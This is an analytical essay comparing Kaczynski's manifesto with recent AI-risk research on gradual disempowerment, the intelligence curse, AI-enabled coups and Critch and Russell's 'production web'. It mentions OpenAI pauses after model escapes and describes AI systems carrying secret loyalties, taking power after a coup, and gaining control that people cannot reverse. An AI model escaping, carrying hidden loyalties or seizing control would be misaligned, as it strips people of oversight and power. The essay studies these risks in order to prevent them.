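Each of OpenAI's pauses followed an escape and was meant to prevent another, and the September pause ended when the company had repaired its defences. Neither pause gave people outside the company any reason to rely on AI less. The September pause is relevant to whether people can switch machines off, because it also stopped OpenAI's internal use of its frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that this lasted 11 days. So a company that relied heavily on AI could briefly do without its best models, though it presumably still had older ones.

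The accord has a similar limit. The companies promised to watch for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to make sure that their models behave as intended, but people can become dependent on machines that behave as intended. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to aim for board committees to review compliance by 31 January 2027. An auditor could approve every control without asking whether customers could still manage if they stopped using the models. The blogger thezvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, "leaving the economic and social impacts".

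Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as a reaction to an incident, because Amodei said that no particular incident had caused it, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The company had gone public only 11 days earlier, so it had commercial reasons to hurry. Even so, Amodei described its voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The measures were meant to improve security and alignment, which would make the models safer to depend on but would not reduce dependence.

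One of Amodei's proposals would require a company that had built a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. Diario TI explains that he wants to prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement. Amodei was therefore resisting the delegation of a kind of decision before anyone had delegated it completely.

But Amodei was reacting to a rapid change. By Anthropic's count, the share of its research that Claude led had risen by about 25 percentage points in six months. At one percentage point a year, the same rise would have taken about 25 years, and no single year's figures would have been alarming. Kaczynski could therefore say that Amodei noticed this transfer because it was too fast to be a drift.

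OpenAI's leaders came closer to the manifesto's argument in paragraph 173. Ya Libnan reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. Such a limit could keep machines from making decisions too complex for people to follow. It would do less to prevent the loss of skills, since people can forget how to do a job even when the machine that takes it over is no better at it than they were. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, but humans could satisfy that principle while having only formal control.

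Amodei's proposed law would also apply only to frontier companies. Sacks complained that such rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses were adopting. Those small models may matter more to the drift argument than the frontier ones, because ordinary businesses use them to make ordinary decisions that people used to make. The law would not require a bank to get permission before replacing its loan officers with such a model.

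So the opposition of 2026 was mostly about incidents and speed, as Kaczynski would have predicted. This supports him only weakly, because people may have accepted slow dependence simply because it was doing them no harm. His prediction also becomes impossible to refute if his defenders call every change that people resist "sudden" and every change they accept "gradual". A fair way to test it is to look for a small, useful step that people resisted before anything had gone wrong.

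In October 1995, a month after The Washington Post printed the manifesto, the European Union adopted a directive that gave people a qualified right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by automated processing. Its present data protection law keeps a similar right. Legislators thus noticed the problem of automated decisions very early, and the protection has lasted for three decades, longer than paragraph 132 would suggest. But because the rule covers only decisions made "solely" by automated processing, a bank can avoid it by giving a person a real part in the decision, and a customer may find it hard to tell whether that person ever disagrees with the machine.

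## The second branch, in which a small elite keeps control

A law that requires a person to be involved in every important decision protects ordinary people only if that person answers to them. In paragraph 174 of the manifesto, Kaczynski supposes that humans keep control of the machines and argues that most people would still lose. A tiny elite would control the large systems "just as it is today", but with better techniques for controlling everyone else and no more need for their work.

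### How this elite would differ from today's

Kaczynski gives no evidence in the passage that a tiny elite was already in control in 1995. In paragraph 67, he quotes Philip Heymann of Harvard Law School, who thought that relatively few people, "maybe 500 or 1,000", made the important decisions. Even if Heymann was right, those people could not do as they liked. Kaczynski observes in paragraph 163 that politicians and executives keep their positions only while their behaviour stays within fairly narrow limits. A president who ordered a massacre would need soldiers willing to carry it out, and a company that stopped paying wages would soon have no staff. An elite that could freely choose between killing everyone else and feeding them would be far more powerful than today's, so the two changes Kaczynski describes would have to give it that extra power.

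Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on how AI could change the incentives of the powerful, argue that states and companies look after people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and because they can affect whether the powerful stay in power, by voting or by threatening to revolt. An elite could safely ignore everyone else only if it needed nobody's work and could also prevent a revolt. Excellent surveillance could prevent a revolt, but the elite would still need people to run the power stations.

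The manifesto offers little support for the claim about control. In paragraph 161, Kaczynski concedes that the system had not yet been impressively successful at controlling people. In many schools, he writes, teachers are too busy taking away knives and guns to try the latest psychological techniques. He expects the techniques to keep improving because technicians enjoy solving such problems and would continue even when the system no longer needed them to, but their enthusiasm doesn't guarantee success. Surveillance is probably a more likely route to control, since machines that can read and listen could watch far more people than any police force, without anyone having to change how people think.

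### The ruthless elite and the "humane" one

Kaczynski calls the masses "a useless burden on the system", but people are a burden to an elite only if it pays for them or wants something they have, such as their land. Otherwise it could ignore them. Kaczynski doesn't include neglect among the outcomes he lists, although it would take less effort than any of them. Neglect could still kill people, as in Moravec's story, where robot industries price humans out of existence without anyone deciding to exterminate them.

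Extermination also requires an elite that agrees on it and can carry it out. Past mass killings needed thousands of participants, some of whom refused or helped the victims escape. Machines that obeyed any order would remove that obstacle, which is the most worrying part of the scenario. The motive is less convincing, at least if the elite is so rich that supporting everyone else costs it little. But ruthless rulers have often killed people for reasons unrelated to saving money.

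A humane elite, on Kaczynski's account, would use propaganda or other techniques to lower the birth rate until the masses died out. This would be slow. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and 8 billion people would take about 33 generations, or more than 800 years, to disappear. The elite's descendants would have to continue the policy for all that time. After ten generations only about 8 million people would be left, and it is hard to see why anyone would still regard them as a burden. A much faster decline would require hardly any births at all, which people would notice. The humane outcome is therefore the least likely of the three to run its full course. (Couples in many countries already choose to have few children without any such scheme, so a falling birth rate would not reveal who was in charge.)

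### The kind elite, without the power process

Kaczynski thought that even if an elite of "soft-hearted liberals" fed everyone and gave them hobbies, someone would have to engineer people to bear such a life. That conclusion depends on his idea of the power process, but his own examples weaken it. In paragraph 38, he notes that not every idle aristocrat becomes bored, and mentions Emperor Hirohito, who distinguished himself in marine biology. He calls such pursuits "surrogate activities", goals that people set themselves merely to have something to work towards, and he includes most science, sport, art and career-building among them.

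Kaczynski thinks surrogate activities fail to satisfy many people, perhaps the majority. But he also writes that modern society is full of them and that people generally pursue them with a great deal of autonomy. By his account, then, people in rich countries already live largely on surrogate activities without having been engineered to. If jobs disappeared, some people would miss being needed. That would be a real loss, but it doesn't show that everyone's drives would have to be altered.

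A reader who rejects the power process can still object to the kind elite. It would force "treatment" on anyone who was dissatisfied. If it altered people's drives, it would choose what made them happy, and do so to suit itself. Everyone else would also live at its mercy. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that people are unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does, so a slave with a gentle master is still unfree. Pettit's account supports Kaczynski's claim that these people "will not be free" better than the power process does, because it holds however much they enjoy their hobbies.

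Another, more practical problem is that a kind elite may have unkind successors. Suppose each generation carries a 5% chance that a ruthless elite takes over and does something irreversible. The chance of avoiding this for 20 generations is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. The 5% is invented, but under any constant risk the chance of avoiding this outcome shrinks with each generation. Democracies can also end up with ruthless leaders, but voters have some chance of removing them in time.

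### Workers as a source of revenue

All three outcomes depend on people becoming superfluous, meaning that nobody with power needs their work any longer. Kaczynski evidently thought that being needed gives people power, since he writes in paragraph 177 that the people who make the system run "therefore have all the power". Taxes offer a simple test of how much ordinary people would lose if they were no longer needed.

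In an economy with a total income of 100 and a 25% tax on all of it, the government collects 25. If workers earn 60, they pay 15 of the 25. If machines take over most of the work and workers earn only 10, they pay 2.5, and the owners of the machines pay the other 22.5. The government has as much money as before, but it now gets 10% of its revenue from workers instead of 60%.

Suppose a schooling programme costs 2 and raises workers' earnings by a fifth. When labour earns 60, the programme adds 12 to earnings and 3 to revenue, which is more than its cost. It breaks even when labour earns 40. When labour earns 10, the programme adds only 0.5 to revenue, and a government that cared only about revenue would cancel it.

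The last column of the table supposes that the economy grows sixfold while labour's share falls to 10%.

| | Labour earns 60 of 100 | Labour earns 10 of 100 | Labour earns 60 of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government revenue | 25 | 25 | 150 |
| Paid by workers | 15 | 2.5 | 15 |
| Workers' share of revenue | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Gain or loss from the schooling programme | +1 | −1.5 | +1 |

In the growing economy, workers are no poorer and the schools still pay for themselves, although the government gets only a tenth of its revenue from workers. This case is realistic. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that labour's share was above the wage-maximising level in all twelve industrialised economies it examined, so a technology that reduced the share would raise pay. A shrinking labour share is therefore a poor measure of how useful workers are. But Kaczynski postulates that machines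 do everything better. If they are also cheap, workers' earnings fall towards nothing no matter how large the economy grows.

The equal tax rate makes the change look easier for governments than it would be. If the government taxes labour at 30% and capital at 15%, its revenue drops from 24 to 16.5 when labour's earnings fall from 60 to 10. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models countries that tax labour more heavily than capital. In its main scenario, automation raises output by 12%, yet the deficit grows by nearly one percentage point of output, mostly because income shifts to capital. The model assumes that everyone keeps a job, so the real deficit could be larger. Such governments would have less reason to support workers and would find that support harder to fund.

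### What oil states reveal

Rentier states, which get their income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens, are the closest thing to a real test of the premise. Drago and Laine make the comparison, as do Kulveit and co-authors in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI before governments lose the incentive to, goes further and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

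That is hard to believe of Oman. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea from Eibl and Hertog's *From Rents to Welfare* (2024). Both countries had resource income of just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and both spent decades under a single autocrat. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor.

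Neither ruler needed his people's taxes, so something else must explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog think it was fear, and argue that the rulers of oil states spend on welfare to win people over when a subversive movement threatens the whole regime. They studied Oman in the 1960s and 1970s, when its rulers were fighting a rebellion, and then compared oil-rich and oil-poor states around the world.

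This contradicts the idea that rulers look after only the people whose work they need. It fits the broader idea that rulers look after people who can help or hurt them, but Kaczynski's elite would have techniques to stop people from hurting it. Drago and Laine give a similar reply. They doubt that fear of revolt would protect people for long, because a regime can return to repression once the threat has passed. They also expect AI to let a state detect nearly all serious threats, and think cheap armed drones could make uprisings hopeless.

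Rulers can also keep paying people whose work they don't need. According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, Iraq's government employs about 40% of the workforce and pays them twice as much as private employers do. The Center describes these salaries as an inefficient way to share out oil money rather than payment for productive work. The employees may be superfluous in Kaczynski's sense, but the government still supports them.

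Researchers disagree about whether oil also reduces people's political power. The political scientist Michael Ross reviewed the evidence in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013) and found robust support for the claim that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. But in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2008) tracked individual countries over time and found no link between dependence on oil or minerals and either damage to democracy or less complete transitions to it. In the published version (2011), they argue that researchers who compare countries can mistake the effects of other lasting differences for the effect of resources. For example, a country may have both oil and a monarch without oil being the reason it has a monarch.

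This is a serious objection, but long histories include years that are of little use for studying governments that depend on oil income. In many countries, foreign companies kept much of that income until governments nationalised the industry, often in the 1970s.

Norway is the most encouraging case. Drago and Laine report that its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each citizen, and they credit the strong democracy and capable civil service it had before it found oil. They also cite a study in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. But only about 30% of Norway's state revenue comes from oil, so the government still needs its people's work and taxes. Even the ruler of Equatorial Guinea needs soldiers, so no oil state shows what happens when rulers need nobody.

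### Votes, property and redistribution

Pensioners receive an income although nobody needs their work, so they seem to be a counterexample. Kaczynski answered this objection in *The techies' wet-dreams* (2016), an attack on people such as Kurzweil who expect technology to bring a utopia and perhaps immortality. He argued that governments and companies take care of useless people only while they need the majority. Most people, he wrote, feel compassion and would bitterly resent a system that they expected to discard them when they grew old. He concluded that this reason for restraint disappears once everyone is useless.

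Kaczynski cited cuts to pensions and benefits in the United States and Europe as evidence that the change had begun. Most of the reports he used date from the years after the financial crisis of 2008, which explains the cuts at least as well as the change he described. When a newspaper reported in 2016 that household incomes had risen, he attributed the rise to the economic cycle, but he did not use the cycle to explain the earlier cuts.

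Kaczynski also left out that pensioners vote. An electorate without jobs could still vote itself an income, and officials might pay it because the law required them to. Property can also protect people whose work nobody needs. Courts protect the income of people who live on inherited fortunes, and politicians take their calls. The elite in Kaczynski's scenario might rely on the same protection, since its members would own machines they no longer knew how to run. But a legal system strong enough to secure the elite's machines would also tend to secure other people's houses and pensions. The elite would have to rely on force to keep its own property while taking everyone else's.

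Rivalry within the elite could help ordinary people too. In paragraph 163, Kaczynski allows that several organisations might both cooperate and compete, and a faction that was losing might promise the public a share of the wealth in return for support. It would have reason to do so only if the public's support could help it win. Drago and Laine illustrate this with the history of weapons. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Armies of machines could again let a small elite dominate, because a faction would gain little from recruiting people.

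Drago and Laine also warn that a state that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income could fall behind states that didn't. How far behind would depend on the cost as a share of total income. If supporting everyone costs 20, that is 20% of total income in an economy of 100 but about 3% in an economy of 600. A rival would gain little from saving 3%, unless machines had raised the cost of support by bidding up the price of the land and energy people need to live, as Moravec feared.

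Moravec thought governments could delay that outcome. In the extract that Joy quotes, he writes that they could tax robot industries and support human beings "in high style", "perhaps for a long while". This answers the claim that superfluous people must starve, but it doesn't fully answer paragraph 174, because a kind elite would redistribute income too. The important difference is whether people could do anything if the payments stopped. Norwegians can vote out a government that misuses their oil fund, while Kaczynski's contented hobbyists would depend on the elite's continued generosity.

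### Two arguments from 2025

Drago and Laine reach a conclusion close to Kaczynski's without imagining an elite that makes plans for the masses. In their account, companies first stop hiring beginners and then replace more senior staff, because rivals that automate would otherwise beat them. AI companies earn money from everything their systems do, governments come to depend on taxing those companies, and powerful people no longer get a return from spending on schools or wages. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether that share rises toward the share that oil states get from oil, which they put at 75% for Saudi Arabia.

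The typical result would be neglect, which is missing from Kaczynski's list of outcomes. The argument doesn't depend on the power process either, since people who can't afford food are badly off on any theory of well-being. Drago and Laine also deny that this future is inevitable. While Kaczynski wanted to destroy the system, they want to protect the world against AI catastrophes, strengthen democratic institutions and give ordinary people AI that serves individual users.

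Paragraph 174 contains a possible objection to giving everyone AI. Kaczynski grants that the average man might control his own car or computer, but thinks that owning such machines would give people no say over the large systems. A personal AI might help someone write a business plan while a few companies owned the data centres it ran on. Private machines would give people leverage only if, like iron weapons, they were useful enough in large numbers that the powerful needed their owners' cooperation.

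*AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about how a small group could take power in the first place. A coup normally needs soldiers, officials and others to cooperate, and they can refuse. Davidson and his co-authors argue that AI could make their cooperation unnecessary. A head of state could replace them with AI systems loyal only to himself. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that the government and army later adopted. Or a few people could keep the most powerful AI for themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons or attack computer networks.

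Kaczynski describes no seizure of power, because he thinks the elite already has it. In his scenario the whole population becomes superfluous, but a coup would only require replacing the people whose refusal could stop it, which could happen while most people still had jobs. The report therefore exposes a weakness in the hope that votes and property will protect people who are no longer useful, since that protection depends on whoever enforces the law remaining loyal to it. But the report also treats the danger as one that people can reduce, and it proposes remedies including rules against AI helping with coups, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing powerful systems among several independent bodies. If machines that obeyed the courts replaced police and soldiers, for instance, an elite that lost an election could not simply order the machines to ignore the result.

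### Whether the elite would stay in control

An elite would have the same reasons as ordinary people to leave decisions to machines, since its members would also want better results and find the decisions too complex. Perhaps only a thousand people would be trying to understand medicine, energy, finance and war. Random checks of the machines' decisions would help only if someone could still recognise an error, and an elite that had made everyone else useless, or engineered them to be docile, would have lost most of the experts it could have asked.

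The elite might also lack the will to keep control. Kaczynski observes in paragraph 34 that aristocracies that have to fight for their position stay vigorous, while secure ones usually become bored and demoralised. An elite with nothing to fear from the masses would be very secure, so his own theory of psychology suggests that its members would let the machines run things and spend their time on hobbies, much like the people they looked after.

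Drago and Laine take the replacement of staff almost as far. In the last stage, which they call their most speculative, a company's board notices that AI runs the business better than the chief executive does and replaces the executives too. But they write that powerful organisations will probably be under human control "at least for a while". A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* at LessWrong, an online forum, doubted that this arrangement could be stable. The reader argued that AI that can do every job would already be dangerous, and that rival developers would keep making it more intelligent while understanding little of how it works.

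Using AI to seize power could shorten the period of human control further. In a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, another reader pointed out that people who used AI to take over a country would have to trust it, and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. If the AI had aims of its own, it could take power for itself.

By 2016 Kaczynski no longer expected the elite to last. In *The techies' wet-dreams*, he argued that competing systems such as governments and corporations will eliminate human beings, "elite or not", once they are no longer useful. People would have to be useful enough, compared with machines, to justify their greater need for food, housing, sleep and entertainment. Merging with machines would only delay the end, since any human part would be replaced when an artificial one did better. The systems might remove people in stages to reduce the risk of rebellion. In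 1995 he had required machines to do all things better than people, but by 2016 he required only that they make better technical decisions about keeping the dominant systems alive.

In this version, elite control becomes a stage on the way to the loss of human control. The change makes Kaczynski's view more consistent with paragraph 163, where even the powerful have little freedom, but it relies on his theory of self-propagating systems, in which competition eliminates whatever doesn't provide an advantage. That theory applies best to an elite divided into many rivals, because a faction that insisted on understanding its machines would fall behind the others. A united elite would have no competitors, so it could keep its members in training, limit what the machines were allowed to decide and accept slower progress. But it would have to stay united for generations, and nobody outside it could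 correct its mistakes.

An elite is therefore more likely to drift into dependence than to keep control indefinitely, though no one knows how long this would take. The delay matters because an elite that kept control for even twenty years would have time to kill everyone else.

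## How closely the argument matches gradual disempowerment

An elite that no longer understood its machines could lose control of them even if the machines never rebelled. Kulveit and co-authors think everyone could lose control in a similar way as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state.

### The six claims

Kulveit and co-authors build their case in *Gradual Disempowerment* from six claims.

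1. Large social systems such as economies and governments currently serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep these systems serving people. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on human work and thinking.
3. If the systems come to depend less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
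4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so when one stops serving people, others may follow.
6. If several go wrong together, people would probably end up unable to command resources or influence what happens. They might even be unable to keep themselves alive.

AI researchers usually call a system "aligned" if it does what its designers or users want. Kulveit and co-authors apply the word to institutions, so an economy is aligned with people if it tends to produce what they want. Voting and shopping are explicit ways of keeping it aligned. Alignment is implicit when an institution benefits people because it can't run without them. For example, a city whose factories need healthy workers has a reason to build sewers, even if the workers can't vote.

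If machines ran the factories, the city would lose that reason. The workers could still demand sewers at elections, but their explicit influence would probably weaken too, because people without wages have less to spend and less to give to a campaign. The paper suggests that implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. (Even the oil states discussed earlier needed soldiers.)

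Being needed does not guarantee good treatment. Slave owners depended on the work of slaves and used violence to get it. Implicit alignment therefore protects people only if they can withhold their work, or if they work better when they are healthy and willing. This weakens the second claim, but people whose work has no value still lack that protection, since they have nothing to withhold.

The paper extends the idea to culture. Songs, customs and beliefs have so far needed people to pass them on. This limits how much a successful belief can harm its believers, since it would die out if it killed them all. That limit would weaken if AI systems produced and spread most of a society's culture. People might also spend much of their time with AI companions, a possibility Kaczynski does not mention in the passage.

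The fourth claim is about incentives that already exist. A company may earn more from a game if players find it hard to stop playing. Human designers respond to that incentive, but some have scruples and all have limited skill. An AI system that designed games for profit might have fewer scruples and more skill. The harm could therefore grow even while people still had jobs and votes.

### How losses in one area spread

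People who were losing economic power might ask the government to protect them, but Kulveit and co-authors argue that the companies replacing them would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and so grow richer still. This is what they mean by mutual reinforcement among the economy, culture and the state.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose people's influence over the economy and their influence over the government both start at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. Each year, automation removes 4 points of economic influence, and the government restores 1 point for every 20 points of influence people have over it. Any change in economic influence changes influence over the government by the same amount. In the first year, people lose 4 points of economic influence and get 3 back, for a net loss of 1. The government then restores slightly less each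 year, so the net loss grows by 5% a year, and both kinds of influence run out in the 29th year. If influence over the government had stayed at 60, economic influence would have lasted 60 years.

But if both had started at 90, the government would have restored 4.5 points in the first year, more than automation removed, and both would have risen to 100. In this example, the connection speeds up a decline from below 80 points and a recovery from above 80. Mutual reinforcement is therefore a strong reason to act early, but it does not show that people will lose.

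Paragraph 173 contains no such mechanism. In it, Kaczynski writes about society as a whole and never considers whether people might lose control of the economy while keeping control of the government. Kulveit and co-authors can therefore explain why people would not use one institution to correct another, a question Kaczynski leaves open.

### The two arguments compared

| Step | The passage (1995) | Kulveit and co-authors (2025) | Verdict |
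|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | Society survives and runs smoothly, and machines do all things better than people | AI improves step by step until it outcompetes people in almost every role | Close match |
| Motive for delegation | Machines' decisions bring better results | Machines do the job better or more cheaply, and rivals displace anyone who holds back | Partial match |
| Role of complexity | Essential, because machines gain effective control when decisions become too complex for people | Contributory, because people find institutions harder to understand and oversee | Partial match |
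| Absence of a seizure or a decision | Nobody hands over all power, and no machine seizes it | AI systems need not coordinate or seek power | Close match |
| What makes the change irreversible | Switching the machines off would amount to suicide | People no longer have enough influence to change course | Different |
| End state | Machines have effective control, or an elite decides whether everyone else lives | People cannot command resources or influence outcomes, and may die out | Partial match |
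| Remedy | Destroy the industrial system | Measure the problem, limit AI's influence, strengthen human influence and learn to align whole societies | Opposed |

The closest similarity between the two arguments is that humans can lose control without machines seizing power. In both, people also respond sensibly to local incentives. A manager who automates one department need not be lazy or foolish, and she may have no view about who should run society.

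In paragraph 173, people delegate to machines because they like the results, whereas in the 2025 paper, a manager may dislike delegating but do it anyway because otherwise a competitor will take her customers. This competitive pressure is closer to Kaczynski's 2011 theory of self-propagating systems than to paragraph 173.

In both arguments, decisions become too complex for people to understand, but only Kaczynski's argument depends on this. If people could still understand every decision, machines would not gain effective control in the way he describes. On the 2025 account, people could still be disempowered, because they could understand a law and have no influence over whether it passes.

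The two arguments have very similar starting points, but Kaczynski supposes a society that already runs smoothly, while Kulveit and co-authors begin with today's institutions, including the incentives that already harm people.

Both also compare the outcome to being kept as animals. Kaczynski does this at the end of paragraph 174, where a kind human elite looks after people it has engineered to be content. He doesn't repeat the comparison for people who depend on machines. Kulveit and co-authors apply it to people who have lost influence to AI rather than to a human elite.

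### What happens when nobody needs human work

The main structural difference is that "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) bases its whole argument on people no longer being needed, while the manifesto relies on this only in the scenario where an elite keeps control. The paper argues that institutions stop serving people once they stop needing them. In the manifesto's scenario, the elite can do as it likes with people whose work it no longer needs.

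On an imaginary island, machines make every important decision, and nobody could keep the food supply running without them. The machines have no hands, so people do all the fishing, cooking and repairs. This is the outcome described in paragraph 173, because the islanders cannot refuse the machines' decisions. But much of the implicit alignment remains, because nothing works unless the islanders are healthy enough to do their jobs.

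On a second island, robots do all the work, but the work is simple and every islander still knows how to fish and farm. They could live without the robots tomorrow, so paragraph 173's account of dependence doesn't describe them. But companies run by AI own the harbour and most of the land, and the government gets its revenue from taxes on those companies. The 2025 argument fully applies to the islanders because nobody with power needs them, so the government might lease their last fishing grounds to the highest bidder.

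In practice, the two conditions would probably occur together, since machines able to run a complex society could presumably also do much of its work. The examples still show that the arguments differ. Kulveit and co-authors reach an outcome like the one in paragraph 173 through a mechanism that Kaczynski used only in paragraph 174.

Gradual disempowerment shares a weakness with paragraph 174, since anyone who doubts that machines will ever replace most workers has good reason to doubt both arguments. Kulveit and co-authors can answer that people would lose influence gradually. If machines replaced half the workforce, the other half would still have some bargaining power, though less than before.

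People may also keep their jobs but lose influence over what their work achieves. Sharma and colleagues use this possibility to connect their study of chatbot conversations with gradual disempowerment. Teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone, but produce work that reflects values the people would not have expressed by themselves. Economically and culturally important work could then become less aligned with human values without any reduction in staff. Their data do not show that this is happening across the economy, but the possibility means that employment figures alone would give poor warning of disempowerment.

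Kaczynski also presents control by machines and control by an elite as alternatives, whereas Kulveit and co-authors, in their 2025 paper, discuss the danger of power passing to AI systems alongside the more familiar worry that a small group of people will take it. Both could happen in turn, since an elite that took power might later lose it too.

### Why people could not reverse the change

In paragraph 173, people are stuck because they would not survive turning the machines off, whereas in the 2025 paper they can no longer get anything turned off. They lack money, bargaining power and votes that count, and may no longer share a culture that would help them organise.

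The town with the automated food depots illustrates this distinction. Its trained staff and 10 days of stored food made a shutdown survivable, which solves the problem Kaczynski describes. They would not help if the company that owned the depots refused to let the staff in and the courts supported the company. To prevent that, the town would need enforceable rights over the depots. If it had those rights but no trained staff, it could order a shutdown, but its residents could starve.

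A society worried about both arguments would therefore need to preserve skills and reserves, and also the political and economic power to use them. The 2025 account is harder to test. People can rehearse a shutdown for a day to see what fails, but they can't easily test whether the government would still look after them if they were no longer useful.

### Reform or revolution

Kaczynski rules out reform in paragraph 2. In paragraph 166 he tells opponents of industrial society to increase the stresses within it and spread an ideology hostile to technology. After a breakdown, they should destroy the factories and burn the technical books so that nobody can rebuild industrial society. He has no plan for what should follow, and writes in paragraph 182 that his goal is "only to destroy the existing form of society".

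Kulveit and co-authors want to keep the existing society and propose four kinds of intervention:

- Measuring human and AI influence, for example by tracking how much income goes to workers and how far AI takes part in making laws.
- Preventing AI from gaining too much influence, by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems can own or taxing the income they generate.
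- Strengthening human influence, through better democratic procedures, AI whose work people can understand, and AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests.
- Learning how to align a whole society of people and machines, which the authors regard as a research problem that goes beyond aligning each machine.

"Gradual Disempowerment" admits that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process it describes. In May 2025 Raymond Douglas, a co-author, followed the paper with a list of research projects, which suggests the work was still at an early stage.

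The proposals also rely on governments to impose the taxes and restrictions, yet under the thesis governments are among the institutions that may stop serving people. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, identifies another obstacle, which is that the danger comes from AI that is good at many tasks, and people want such AI for its benefits. Chin therefore expects most of the protection to come later, from how society introduces the machines and whether people's economic needs are met.

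Pessimists Archive objects that too much regulation would almost certainly make control by an elite more likely. This is a reasonable objection to a licence that only the largest companies could afford. It is a weak objection to measuring influence or improving elections, and a tax on AI income could make power less concentrated.

Kaczynski's remedy would restore a grim form of implicit alignment, because landowners and warlords would again need peasants and soldiers after a collapse. But the powerful have needed people in that way for most of history, and people often suffered terribly, so this is a poor reason to let billions die. The 2025 paper identifies particular arrangements that have made institutions serve people, which reformers could try to preserve. Kaczynski denied that any such reform could work, and the paper does not show that its own proposals would.

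### Critch and Russell's "production web"

In 2023, two years before the paper, the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell told a story that combines both mechanisms. Their paper, *TASRA*, classifies the ways AI could harm whole societies according to who is responsible, and the story illustrates harm for which nobody in particular is to blame.

The scenario begins with software that advises managers. The advice is profitable, so managers let the software direct their staff and eventually automate most of their own jobs. Another version of the software does engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, machines can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. Most workers who lose their jobs get generous severance pay, goods become cheaper, and the average quality of life improves in almost every country. Companies that insist on keeping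 human workers fall behind, and nearly all of them automate or close.

Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing then begin trading mainly with one another, forming a "production web" that can operate without outside help. They pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which they learned by imitating human business leaders. Auditors can't understand how the companies work, and board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the web is harmful, people depend on it for their basic needs and cannot stop it. It then uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

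The early part of Critch and Russell's account closely resembles paragraph 173 of the manifesto. Each step brings real benefits, people gradually lose control, and their understanding fails. Critch and Russell compare the resulting dependence to that of ants that live on acacia trees and lose the ability to digest other food. In their best case, a shutdown would cause decades of economic hardship and possibly famine. This is somewhat less absolute than the manifesto's "suicide", and people would still have a choice, though a terrible one.

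The later part of Critch and Russell's story resembles gradual disempowerment. Once the companies can produce for and sell to one another, neither production nor sales gives them a reason to protect people. This holds only if the companies need nothing that people control. If they still needed a mineral from mines that people ran, the miners could use that to bargain. The story shows that the sequence is coherent, but Critch and Russell offer it as fiction and do not estimate how likely it is.

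Critch and Russell are more hopeful than Kaczynski about preventing gradual harm. One of their comparisons is to lead in food. Nobody notices the amount in a single meal, but small amounts can slowly damage mental health, so regulators test food to prevent this. A small loss of human control in each transaction might also go unnoticed unless somebody measured the total. Critch and Russell want similar regulation of algorithms, and they want AI systems whose workings company staff and outside auditors can understand.

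### Accumulative risk and the loss of skill

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, which a superintelligent AI causes in one abrupt event, from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions interact until they pass critical thresholds. An earlier version of the paper (2024) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who considers existential catastrophes decisive moments by nature. Kasirzadeh objects that this view overlooks catastrophes that develop more slowly, from harms that researchers usually discuss as ethical or social problems.

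Her route is gradual, but it fits neither of Kaczynski's branches well. Manipulation, insecurity and surveillance do damage from the start, while the steps in paragraph 173 improve results. Her scenario also ends with society collapsing, whereas the passage assumes that society runs smoothly. The nearest match elsewhere in the manifesto is the breakdown Kaczynski hoped for, since he argues in paragraph 3 that if the system is going to break down, it should do so sooner rather than later.

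Chin groups accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment together as "gradual loss of control", defined as minor disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. This definition fits Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk better than Kulveit and co-authors' 2025 account of gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require a triggering event. Chin's own step-by-step pathway is closer to the 2025 account: AI becomes widely useful, it displaces workers, and people can no longer afford to live.

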